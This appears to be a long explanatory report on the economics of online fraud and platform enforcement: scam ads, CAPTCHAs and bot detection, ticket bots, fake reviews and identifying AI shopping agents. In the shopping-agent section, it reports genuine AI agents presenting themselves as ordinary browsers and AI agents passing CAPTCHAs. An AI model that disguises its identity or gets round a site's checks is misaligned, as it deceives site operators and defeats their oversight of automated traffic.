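Private plaintiffs suing Meta over scam ads have often struggled. A federal judge threw out a case about fraudsters' property ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed two proposed class actions over schemes that cost investors nearly $30 million, because federal securities law barred the state-law claims.

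Meta also relies on Section 230, an American law that generally shields websites from liability for what other people post. *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its use against a suit over investment ads that showed real advisers' faces. The Consumer Federation of America, which sued Meta in April 2026, argues that the law does not give the company sweeping immunity (*Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, MediaPost, 2026). It accuses Meta of misleading users about how common scam ads are and what the company does about them. Such claims, including similar ones from Rhode Island, may have a better chance because they concern Meta's own statements.

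European Union regulators can act against Meta without having to prove a private plaintiff's case. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to their users. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) faults Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk and suggests advertiser verification as one remedy. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can still contest them.

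If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $9.9 billion on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. That is nearly ten times the penalties Meta had expected and more than a year's income from the higher-risk scam ads. The actual fine could be far smaller, and a single fine has to outweigh income that continues every year. Making Meta liable for victims' losses would instead raise H for each fraudster it left in place. Meta estimated that such liability could cost it up to $9.3 billion in Europe and Britain.

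## CAPTCHAs and the detection of automated visitors

Checking every customer's identity costs money and drives some customers away, as Meta's estimates showed. Many websites have settled for the weaker test of whether the visitor is a person. People can open only so many accounts or buy only so many tickets in an hour, but a program can continue as long as its owner pays for the computers.

### A task that people pass and programs fail

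In 1999 the technology site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school for computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT then wrote their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other university reached 1,000. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues used this story in *CAPTCHA* (2003) to explain why a website might want to admit only people. A CAPTCHA is a program that generates and grades tests that most people can pass but current programs can't. Yahoo used one of their designs, a distorted word that visitors had to type, to stop bots from opening free email accounts.

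Nobody can prove that a machine will never pass a CAPTCHA, so von Ahn and colleagues borrowed an approach from cryptography, which relies on problems that experts have tried and failed to solve. In their definition, at least a share α of people must pass the test with probability above β, and any program that passes with probability above η must provide a way to solve a hard problem in AI. "Hard" meant only that no current program could solve the problem and that researchers agreed it would be difficult. They called this a win-win because either the test would keep bots out or somebody would have advanced AI.

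Repeating the test widens any gap between people and programs. If a program passes 10% of the time, requiring two passes in a row cuts its success rate to 1%, while a person who passes 90% of the time still succeeds 81% of the time. But this works only while people pass more often than programs, and von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that many AI researchers expected to eventually solve all the kinds of problems these tests use.

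### Hired solvers

CAPTCHAs first failed without any advance in AI. A person who solves one may want an account for themselves or may be working for someone who wants thousands. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied the businesses that sold this labour. A customer's software sent an image of the puzzle to the service, a worker typed the answer, and the software entered it on the website.

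Over about five months, the researchers sent puzzles from 26 sources, including Google, PayPal and Wikipedia, to eight services that charged between $1 and $20 per 1,000 answers. Seven of the services answered 86% to 89% correctly, and the eighth about 80%. The median answer took 14 seconds, quick enough for most websites. Paying more did little to improve speed or accuracy. The $20 service had a median time of 9.4 seconds, while one that advertised $1 took 9.6 seconds and was only about one percentage point less accurate.

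Workers' pay fell from as much as $10 per 1,000 puzzles in 2007 to about 75 cents in 2010, as recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. A worker who took ten seconds per puzzle would have earned 27 cents an hour at the 2010 rate. Boing Boing's *Virtual sweatshops versus CAPTCHAs* (2012) reported that one service charged 70 cents to $1 per 1,000.

At first, software could not compete with this labour. One program that read reCAPTCHA's distorted words solved 30% of puzzles from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009, while people solved 75% to 90%. reCAPTCHA changed its puzzles again soon after the program became public. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a solver that cost $10,000 to write and worked 30% of the time would have to attempt over 65 million puzzles before it became cheaper than workers at 50 cents per 1,000.

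A website could make the solver useless long before then by changing the puzzle, and each change forced the attacker to pay the fixed cost F in the profit condition again. Spam filtering reverses these roles, because the spammer changes the message and the defender has to recognise it.

### When machines overtook people

Changing the puzzle stops working once the same software can solve many kinds of puzzle. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 puzzles of the types used on popular websites and compared their results with those of bots in published attacks.

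| Puzzle | People's time | People's accuracy | Bots' time | Bots' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 seconds | 50–84% | Under 1 second | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3–5 seconds | 71–85% | 1.4 seconds | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 seconds | 81% | 17.5 seconds | 85% |
| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 14.9 seconds | 98% |

The bots' results came from separate studies, so people and machines did not face exactly the same puzzles, but for distorted text the gap in accuracy is too large for this to matter much. Requiring several correct answers in a row now also hurts people more than bots. If a website required three, someone with 84% accuracy would succeed 59% of the time and the bot more than 99%.

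*Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) compared a bot with a human under the same conditions and found no significant difference in how many challenges each had to solve. The bot eventually passed every test, whereas earlier bots solved only 68% to 71%.

General-purpose AI agents at first did worse than these purpose-built bots. In the 2025 benchmark Open CaptchaWorld, which contains 20 kinds of puzzle, people passed 93.3% of the time and the best agent 40%. When the company Roundtable tested agents on reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles later that year, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) reported that newer models passed up to 90% of the time on some logic puzzles that had been hard for agents.

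### What replaced the puzzles

Websites now try to identify bots without setting a puzzle, or set one only when a visitor looks suspicious. They examine the visitor's browser, network address, behaviour and device. Each method relies on something ordinary people have and a fraudster would need in bulk.

A browser fingerprint combines details such as the browser's version, screen size, installed fonts and how the computer draws graphics. A thousand visits from identical rented servers look odd because real visitors' computers vary. Fraudsters therefore need many different, ordinary-looking browsers. These became cheaper as developers built software to control real browsers and disguise their details, and as criminals began selling fingerprints copied from infected computers. Genesis Market, which the FBI and its partners shut down in 2023, had offered data from more than 1.5 million computers.

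Websites that check network reputation distrust traffic from data centres, which makes home internet addresses valuable to fraudsters. The operators of Methbot and 3ve had to fake or hijack these addresses, but fraudsters can now rent access to other people's connections from companies called residential proxy services. Some of these companies pay people to share their connections, and others use malware. American prosecutors said in 2024 that one service, 911 S5, had used infected computers with more than 19 million addresses and earned its operator about $99 million.

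Behavioural scoring assesses whether a visitor's record of activity looks human. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, introduced in 2018, gives each visit a score between 0 and 1 and leaves the website to decide what to do with it. Such systems can consider a visitor's mouse movements, typing and past use of the web. Software can imitate mouse movements, as Methbot's did, and a fraudster can build up a browsing history or buy an old account. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* found evidence that cookies and browsing history strongly affected whether reCAPTCHA treated a visitor as human.

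In device attestation, a phone or computer uses a security chip to prove that it is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its software. Apple introduced a version for websites in 2022. Fraudsters then need real devices, but used phones are cheap and one operator can run racks of them. Attestation also cannot show that a person is holding the phone. Attestation works better if the issuer limits how many visits each device can attest to. If a $50 phone lasts a year and can attest to ten visits a day, each visit costs the fraudster about 1.4 cents, or 14 times as much as a CAPTCHA answer at $1 per 1,000.

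None of these resources is a chokepoint like the spammers' merchant banks, because many suppliers can provide home addresses or used phones, and a fraudster who loses one supplier can move to another. All four methods also test whether a visit looks ordinary, not whether it is honest, so they can reject a shopping agent that a real customer has sent.

### The cost to honest visitors

*Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) was a 13-month study of more than 3,600 people who used one version of reCAPTCHA to create accounts or recover passwords at a large university. It estimated that people worldwide had spent 819 million hours on that version, worth at least $6.1 billion in wages, and concluded that websites should stop using it. The worldwide total is a rough extrapolation from one university, whose users may be quicker than average.

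An average also doesn't show that some people can't pass at all. Von Ahn and colleagues had noted that a person's language or colour blindness could affect the result. Blind people usually need an audio version. *How Good Are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (Bursztein and colleagues, 2010) found that audio versions took an average of 28 seconds, and that three listeners given the same recording all agreed on the answer only 31% of the time.

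Checks that run in the background save visitors time but collect more information about them. A fingerprint can track someone across sites even after they delete their cookies. People who use privacy tools, clear their history or share an IP address with strangers look less ordinary and are likely to face more challenges. Attestation can reveal less. Apple's system, for example, lets a website confirm that a device is genuine without learning which device it is. But attestation also gives device makers a say in who can use the web. In 2023 Google abandoned a proposal for attestation in web browsers after critics objected that websites could use it to exclude unapproved browsers and devices.

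### Whether raising the attacker's costs is enough

Defenders reply that a CAPTCHA does not have to stop every bot. Motoyama and colleagues argued that CAPTCHAs make attacks more expensive with little disruption, so websites can use heavier defences less often. At $1 per 1,000 answers, a CAPTCHA adds a tenth of a cent to c, the cost of an attempt in the profit condition.

Storm's pharmacy campaign earned about $4 per million messages, so it took 250 messages to earn the tenth of a cent that one CAPTCHA answer costs. If every message had required a CAPTCHA, the answers would have cost 250 times what the spam earned. In practice, one answer lets the spammer open an account and send many messages from it. At Storm's rate of earnings, the CAPTCHA makes the spam unprofitable only if the email provider closes the account before it has sent 250. The defenders' reply is therefore reasonable for low-value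 abuse on a site that removes bad accounts quickly.

The argument leaves out the time that honest visitors lose. At the American minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, ten seconds of a person's time is worth about two cents, or 20 times what the attacker pays for an answer. If 1,000 honest people and ten fraudsters sign up, the honest people lose $20 worth of time to make the fraudsters spend a total of one cent. The website loses little unless visitors give up and leave.

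A tenth of a cent per answer is also negligible to a fraudster who earns a lot from each success. Someone who makes $50 by reselling a concert ticket could buy 50,000 answers and break even.

### Ticket bots and the BOTS Act

Artists often limit how many tickets each person can buy, so more fans can get them at the original price. Brokers can resell popular tickets for much more, so they use bots to buy tickets quickly and multiple accounts to get around the limits. *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events* (Shearer, 2026) estimates that brokers' markups and excessive platform charges add over $11 billion a year to the price of American events. Brokers can charge a markup without breaking the rules, however.

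In 2016 Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act, which bans getting around the technical measures that ticket sellers use to enforce their posted limits. It also bans selling tickets obtained this way if the person selling them took part in the evasion, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, has also used it against brokers who open large numbers of accounts.

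The FTC brought no cases for the first four years. In January 2021 three New York brokers settled the first ones for $31 million in penalties, but paid only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest. In August 2025 the FTC sued a Maryland broker over hundreds of thousands of tickets, including thousands for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour (CBS News, *Thousands of tickets to Taylor Swift and other events illegally resold*). In July 2026 a Georgia company, Elite Events and Tickets, agreed to pay $300,000 over allegations that it had illegally bought and resold millions of dollars' worth of tickets (Sicurella 2026, *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica*). In October the government sued another reseller, REPS & Co, which it accuses of using thousands of accounts to make more than $120 million in profit (Houghton 2026, *Live Music Industry News*).

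The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) put the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation, so Elite's payment was less than the maximum for six violations. With so few cases and such small payments, a broker could reasonably have treated the law as a minor business expense, at least until the latest lawsuits.

### The case against Ticketmaster

Ticketmaster sells tickets for about 80% of major American concert venues and also runs a resale marketplace. In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued it and its parent company, Live Nation, for allegedly tolerating brokers who broke ticket limits while publicly blaming them. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalties, And Other Relief* (2025) describes a "triple dip": Ticketmaster can collect fees from the broker who buys a ticket, from the same broker when it resells the ticket, and from the fan who buys it. Ticketmaster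 charged $3.7 billion in fees on resale tickets from 2019 to 2024, although not all of those tickets came from brokers who broke the limits.

Suppose Ticketmaster earns $20 in fees on a ticket whether a fan or a broker buys it, and might earn another $50 if a broker resells it. In the ban condition from the Meta case, H is the platform's cost of leaving a rule-breaker in place. Here H is negative unless fines, lawsuits or angry artists cost the company more than the extra fees. When H is negative, better detection would not change the company's decision, because it would lose money by blocking the broker even if it were certain of the violation.

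The FTC's evidence suggests that detection was not the main obstacle to enforcing ticket limits. According to the FTC, an internal review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets to 2,594 events, an average of 95 tickets per event. Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation and Ticketmaster sued by FTC* dates that finding to 2018. Ticketmaster also offered brokers TradeDesk, a program that gathered tickets from many accounts in one place and, the FTC alleges, let the company see who was exceeding the limits. A senior executive wrote that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy". In 2021 Ticketmaster decided against outside identity checks because, in the words the FTC quotes, they were "too effective".

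The company's opponents chose these excerpts, and the full documents may change how they should be interpreted. For example, identity checks would also have inconvenienced honest fans. But the account figures are specific enough to test against Ticketmaster's records at trial.

Ticketmaster denies wrongdoing. It argues that Congress wrote the BOTS Act to protect ticket sellers from scalpers, and that the FTC treated Ticketmaster as the protected party in earlier cases (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). It also says it has spent more than $1 billion fighting scalping since 2010 and blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025. The number of blocked attempts doesn't show how many succeeded, and it has little bearing on brokers whose accounts the company could already see.

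Its better argument is that liability could discourage platforms from limiting ticket purchases. The law applies only when a seller has limits and measures to enforce them, so a company with neither would face no liability. If courts punish platforms whenever a broker gets past their controls, platforms might drop the limits or close their resale marketplaces. This risk depends on how courts read the "knew or should have known" condition. A platform that missed a well-hidden broker would have a stronger defence than one that saw thousands of linked accounts and kept selling the tickets. Artists who want limits could also resist their removal, though Ticketmaster's hold on major venues gives them few alternatives.

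A judge refused to dismiss the case on 28 September 2026. Live Nation filed an amended answer with 12 defences a month later, and on 19 November the FTC and the states asked the judge to strike out ten of them (Houghton, *Live Nation Legal Tracker*, 2026). At the maximum penalty, fines for about 70,000 violations would equal the $3.7 billion in resale fees, but courts can set penalties far below the maximum. The FTC wants a jury trial starting on 24 April 2028, while Live Nation has asked for a trial before a judge alone on 2 October 2028 (Hypebot, *Live Nation Posts Record Q3 2026 Despite Ongoing Lawsuits*, 2026).

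## Fake reviews and disposable seller accounts

Ticket brokers needed thousands of accounts at once to get around purchase limits, but a seller who cheats customers can manage with one at a time if it can be replaced for free once it gets bad ratings. Marketplaces such as eBay and Amazon rely on ratings to keep sellers honest, and a dishonest seller can get around them by abandoning an account with a bad record or buying a good record.

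### What cheap names cost newcomers

In 2001, Friedman and Resnick published a model of trade in which people can abandon their records. Strangers trade in random pairs, round after round. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but not who is using the name. In dollar terms, two honest traders earn $1 each. If only one cheats, the cheater earns $2 and the victim loses $1. If both cheat, neither earns anything.

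Traders can safely trust newcomers when names are permanent, because they can punish anyone who has just cheated. If new names are free, a cheat can drop the old one and come back as a trusted newcomer. To prevent this, the market has to make a new name worth less than an old one. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by trading honestly while established traders cheat them some of the time.

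Suppose a tenth of the traders in a large market leave each round and newcomers replace them. Established traders must then cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings, by Friedman and Resnick's formula. A newcomer loses an average of 5 cents in the first round, while an established trader earns $1.06. An established trader who cheats another gains an extra $1 now but, as a newcomer, earns $1.11 less in the next round. The trader has a one-in-ten chance of leaving before then, so the expected loss is $1, which cancels the gain.

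Nobody now has a reason to cheat and restart, but every honest newcomer earns less as a result. The average trader earns about 95 cents a round instead of $1. If a fifth of the traders left each round, the average would fall to 89 cents.

In theory, a market could avoid this loss if everyone trusted newcomers until someone cheated, then stopped cooperating altogether. But a single mistake, or one person who enjoyed causing trouble, would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large market with occasional mistakes, no arrangement that traders would have reason to follow does much better than making newcomers accept worse terms. For example, they noted that new sellers on eBay might have to accept lower prices, and that when strangers swapped cards for the game *Magic* online, the one without a reputation had to mail a card first.

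### Entry fees and permanent identifiers

A market can instead charge newcomers openly. In the example, a fee of $1.11 for each new name would deter cheats from starting over, so established traders could treat newcomers honestly. Unlike the computing puzzles proposed for email, a fee wastes no resources, because someone else receives the money.

One fee has to suit everyone. Friedman and Resnick considered a market where some traders are so wealthy that money matters only a hundredth as much to them as it does to others. Deterring those traders from cheating would take a fee of about $111, but an ordinary trader expects to earn only about $10 before leaving and would stay away. A refundable bond would be easier on honest traders, but someone would have to decide who had cheated and should lose it.

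Friedman and Resnick's other remedy is an identifier that each person can obtain only once per market. An intermediary checks who the applicant is, then certifies a new name without seeing it, like someone signing a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The intermediary knows that the person has obtained a name but not which one. Traders could still use ordinary names, but others would distrust those who did. The scheme needs an authority that can tell people apart, and Douceur concluded that such an authority was practically unavoidable. In a market that rates AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the operator, who could otherwise register the same software again.

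Neither remedy stops real people from selling good ratings under their own names, which is how much of the trade in Amazon reviews works.

### The market for fake Amazon reviews

For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021), research assistants visited Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. Between October 2019 and June 2020, they identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting this way. On a typical day in 2020, the researchers could find about 23 such groups, averaging 16,000 members each, though some people probably belonged to several.

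A recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review and received a refund from the seller through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, sellers also paid a cash commission, which averaged $6.24. Because the recruits had bought the products, Amazon labelled their reviews "Verified Purchase".

The seller's main expense was therefore the product itself. Sherry He and colleagues compared two $25 products in a category where Amazon takes 8% of each sale. The dollar amounts below follow from their formula, which includes sales tax and PayPal's fee.

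| | Product that costs $15 to make | Product that costs $20 to make |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one fake review | $19.37 | $24.37 |
| Profit on one ordinary sale | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| Extra sales needed to break even | 2.4 | 8.1 |

The cost of each attempt, c in the profit condition, is far higher than for spam, but a few extra sales cover it. Fake reviews are most profitable for sellers who charge the same price for a product that costs them less and is probably worse.

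After sellers began recruiting reviewers, their products' average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20, although some of the buyers were the recruited reviewers. Sellers tended to cut prices and buy more advertising at the same time, which could explain part of the increase.

To isolate the effect of fake reviews, He and colleagues used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020. The sellers of 74 products started recruiting reviewers around then, so their products gained few reviews. Amazon ranks its best-selling product number one, so a lower number is better. The rank numbers of the 74 products rose by about 22%, while those of the other products fell by about 16%. The 74 products were older and had more reviews to begin with, but the researchers adjusted for this by matching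 similar products. The fake reviews therefore probably increased sales.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of products whose sellers had recruited reviewers on Facebook. It also deleted 23% of the reviews of competing products, some of which may have been honest. The average deleted review had been up for more than 100 days, and half had been up for at least 53. The average recruiting campaign lasted 23 days, so the seller had usually finished recruiting before Amazon acted.

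When sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, sales fell and the share of one-star reviews rose considerably. Among products on sale for less than 60 days when recruiting started, more than 20% of new ratings were one-star two months after it ended. Words such as "broke" and "waste money" distinguished the later one-star reviews from earlier ones. These results are evidence against some economists' suggestion that fake reviews might help good new products overcome buyers' distrust and so avoid Friedman and Resnick's dues.

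### Finding the reviewers that products share

A recruit can make a fake review read like a real one, but sellers have to find their recruits in a limited pool. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) built a network linking Amazon products that had a reviewer in common. Products with bought reviews shared many reviewers and formed tight clusters, while an ordinary product's reviewers were scattered among Amazon's millions of customers.

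The researchers trained classifiers on 80% of the Facebook products and their competitors, then tested them on the rest.

| Information used | Products with bought reviews caught | Other products flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 80% | 16% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 75% | 14% |
| Words in the reviews | 56% | 7% |
| Images | 34% | 21% |
| Everything | 83% | 12% |

The text classifier flagged fewer honest products but missed nearly half of the products with bought reviews. He and colleagues also compared the classifiers across all possible thresholds and found that shared reviewers still separated the two groups better than text did.

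The larger advantage is that shared reviewers are hard to hide. A seller can easily ask reviewers for different wording, but to break up a cluster, sellers would have to stop sharing recruits, and each would need a new supply of people with believable purchase histories.

Even the best classifier makes too many mistakes to justify automatic bans. If sellers had bought fake reviews for 10% of all products, only about 44% of the products it flagged would be among them. Bans would also give sellers a reason to buy fake reviews for a rival's product to get it removed. Instead of bans, He and colleagues recommended moving suspected products down the search results, which would take away the extra sales without closing an honest business.

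They also tried the method on 65,000 home and kitchen products without knowing whose sellers had bought reviews. Two of the 20 clusters contained only 3.4% of the products but about 70% of those their earlier classifier had flagged. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier and the clusters both relied on shared reviewers.

A newer study, *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026), suggests that outsiders can do this work without Amazon's private data. Its method identified 92.2% of known recruits from public information. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 belonged to products that the researchers had independently seen in Facebook recruiting groups. Applied to Amazon reviews collected in 2023, the method placed about one in eight verified five-star reviews in a suspicious cluster. Some of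 those reviews may be genuine, since honest customers can review the same products as recruits.

### Reviews written by AI

A review written with AI is not necessarily fake, since an honest buyer may have used a chatbot to tidy it up. People recruited to post fake reviews may also write them by hand.

Text was never the main cost of a verified review, so language models save little by making it almost free. In the example, nearly all of the $19.37 goes on making the product and paying fees and taxes. AI should make more difference on sites where people can post reviews without buying anything. On Amazon, its main effect is probably to weaken detectors that rely on wording, which makes links between reviewers more valuable as evidence.

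*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) reports that businesses still use the older method of recruiting reviewers, offering free products or commissions for five-star reviews on Amazon and Google Maps, often through Facebook.

### The US rule against fake reviews

Since 21 October 2024, an FTC rule has banned fake reviews, paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, and suppressing negative reviews. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $53,088, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. The National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) explains that the rule lets the FTC seek these penalties directly in federal court.

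For over a year, the FTC took no public action under the rule. On 22 December 2025, it announced warning letters to ten companies. The same day, it issued an order finding that an AI company was not responsible for fake reviews, even though the company had earlier settled with the agency, according to DLA Piper (2025).

In May 2026, the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service and its owner under the rule, according to Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026). In October, a federal court halted the business of Digital Forensics Corporation, which the FTC accuses of using deceptive reviews and false promises to sell help to victims of sexual blackmail (Newsroom America, 2026). In November, the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay customers $100 million to settle FTC claims, including that it had suppressed negative reviews. The settlement also covered broken shipping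 promises and other complaints, so it is weak evidence of what manipulating reviews costs a company.

If a fake review brings in a net profit of $10, a penalty of $53,088 makes it unprofitable once the chance of paying exceeds about one in 5,300. The chance may be lower than that for many Amazon sellers. He et al. found American trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products they studied, and 84% of those sellers were in China, where the FTC would struggle to collect.

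Amazon has instead targeted the organisers, suing more than 10,000 moderators of Facebook groups that arranged reviews, according to *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021). Facebook also took groups down, but such groups had quickly reappeared after earlier removals, according to He et al.

### Rating inflation

Ratings can lose much of their value even if nobody buys them. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large website for hiring remote workers. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%, so a perfect score came to distinguish a worker only from the bottom 15%.

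Scores might have risen because workers improved, so Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with employers' written comments. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The researchers used a model that predicted stars from the comments, and estimated that more than half of the increase in scores over six years was inflation. Among employers who told the website confidentially that they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4% still publicly gave that worker at least four stars.

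Ratings inflate because a bad rating hurts a worker more as good ratings become normal, so employers become less willing to give one. After collecting private ratings for ten months, the website began publishing their averages in batches. Workers usually could not tell who had given which score, so employers had little reason to fear retaliation. The private ratings still started rising immediately, which suggests that many employers did not want to harm someone's prospects. Filippas and colleagues expected less inflation where people rate products or restaurants, because the relationship is less personal.

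Ratings can be informative even when their average is high, if the rare bad ones carry enough weight. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions, ratings had a better than 95% chance of correctly identifying a seller's type. But a cheat who can open a new account for free may abandon the old one before it reaches 25 transactions.

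### Whether platforms profit from inflated ratings

Amazon earns a commission on every purchase by a recruit and every extra sale the review brings, which is $2 per sale on the $25 product in the example. Sellers who recruited reviewers also bought more advertising from Amazon. He et al. did not see Amazon ban many of these sellers or lower their products in its search results. The products kept their improved positions for at least two months after recruiting ended.

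But many of the extra customers would probably have bought a competing product on Amazon anyway, so Amazon's gain is smaller than the seller's. Customers who feel cheated may return the product or stop trusting the ratings. Amazon also said it had spent more than $500 million and employed over 8,000 people in 2019 to fight fraud and abuse of all kinds. That spending is hard to explain if Amazon's aim was to protect $2 commissions, although the figure does not show how much went on reviews.

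The delay in deleting reviews is harder to interpret. The March 2020 purge shows that Amazon could sometimes delete fake reviews quickly enough to keep sellers from benefiting. But always acting that quickly might remove more honest reviews, and Amazon can detect a group of reviewers shared across products only after they have reviewed several. Sherry He and colleagues could not tell whether Amazon was enforcing too little by mistake or had weighed the short-term profit against its reputation. Internal documents that settle this question have been published for Meta but not for Amazon.

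Amazon's treatment of search results is the stronger evidence of weak enforcement. Once Amazon had decided that a product's reviews were fake, it could have ranked the product lower at little cost, because the product that replaced it would also have earned Amazon a commission.

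## AI shopping agents: identification and liability

Amazon designed its ratings and search rankings for human shoppers, but some customers now send an AI agent to choose a product and pay for it. Websites have usually treated automated visitors as unwanted, except for a few familiar ones such as search engine crawlers. But a shopping agent may be acting for a paying customer, so a store that blocks it can lose a sale. The store has to find out who sent a program and what that person has allowed it to do, because telling people from programs no longer helps much.

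### Fake agents and hidden ones

In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular AI agent. All of them went to the sign-in page and failed. The security company Cequence found that attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk (Pogorelec, *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, 2026). These fake visits were about one and a half times as numerous as all the genuine agent visits Cequence counted across five industries that week. Even if every genuine visit had come from the impersonated agent, about 60% of the visits under its name would have been fake.

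The attackers could easily use the name. A browser or bot sends a website its name in a line of text called a user-agent string, and whoever runs the browser or bot can write any name there.

Genuine agents can be just as hard to recognise. The day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, Cequence noticed new automated traffic at a telephone company. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, reviewed bills and added phones to their baskets while presenting themselves as an ordinary desktop browser. They could be identified by how quickly they adopted a browser update. The company's human customers took about two weeks, but this traffic switched almost completely within 48 hours, which suggested that one operator was updating many browsers. Cequence judged more than 270,000 of the transactions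 to be automated but not malicious.

Arkose Labs, another security company, found that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions between July and September 2026 had no verified identity (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). It classed 77.4% of all agent sessions as legitimate. Out of 1,000 agent sessions, about 774 were therefore legitimate, and 756 of those were unverified. A store that blocked every unverified agent would block those 756 sessions and at most 226 others, so no more than 23% of its blocks would be correct.

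Cequence and Arkose both sell bot detection and classified the traffic by their own methods. An independent count of fraudulent visits would need records that stores and their security suppliers rarely publish. The evidence is better for the narrower claim that some well-known agents hide what they are, because that claim also came up in a lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Researchers could test it more widely by sending popular agents to a purpose-built store and recording how each one identified itself.

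Cequence advises stores to ignore the name a visitor gives and watch what it does. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% only read pages or compared products. The rest went further, for example by signing in or buying something, and a store can limit its extra checks to those visits. Cequence's behavioural analysis also blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at one consumer brand in 31 days, and about 82% of that traffic would not have triggered conventional bot detection.

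### Signed requests

Cryptographic signatures can stop strangers from borrowing an agent's name. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard that the web-security company Cloudflare helped to develop, works as follows:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign a short record that includes the store's domain, the time and an expiry time. It sends the signature along with the address of the public key.
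3. The store looks up the public key and checks that the signature matches the record, that the record names its own domain and that the time has not run out.

An impostor can copy an agent's name but cannot produce its signature without the private key. Someone who intercepts a signature cannot use it at a different store, because the signed record names the store it was meant for. They could reuse it at the same store until it expires, unless the store also requires a one-time number and rejects repeats. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025.

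But anyone can publish a key, just as a spammer can register a domain and pass every email authentication check. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature, but Visa also vets agents and keeps a directory of the approved ones' public keys. The signed record also contains a one-time number and shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent can pass on details that help the store recognise an existing customer. An operator that loses Visa's approval can't simply return under a new domain, so a ban should hurt it more than it would under Web Bot Auth alone.

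### Signed permission to buy

Stores and banks also need to know what the customer agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, records this in signed statements called mandates. In the version Google published in September 2025, the process depends on whether the customer is present to approve the purchase.

Suppose a customer's agent finds a pair of running shoes for $115. The store signs a description of the basket and its price. If the customer is present, they check the basket and create a cart mandate by signing it too, using a key on their device. A customer who expects to be away can instead sign an intent mandate in advance. It might allow the agent to buy a certain model in size 9 for up to $120 before Friday. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the customer's bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

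| Signature | What a valid one proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Someone with the operator's private key sent the request | Whether the operator is honest and who the customer is |
| Visa's protocol | The same, and that Visa approved the agent | Whether the agent still behaves as it did when Visa vetted it |
| AP2 cart mandate | Someone with the customer's key approved this basket and price | Whether a fraudster deceived the customer, and whether the goods will arrive |
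| AP2 intent mandate | Someone with the customer's key approved these limits | Whether the agent chose well within them |

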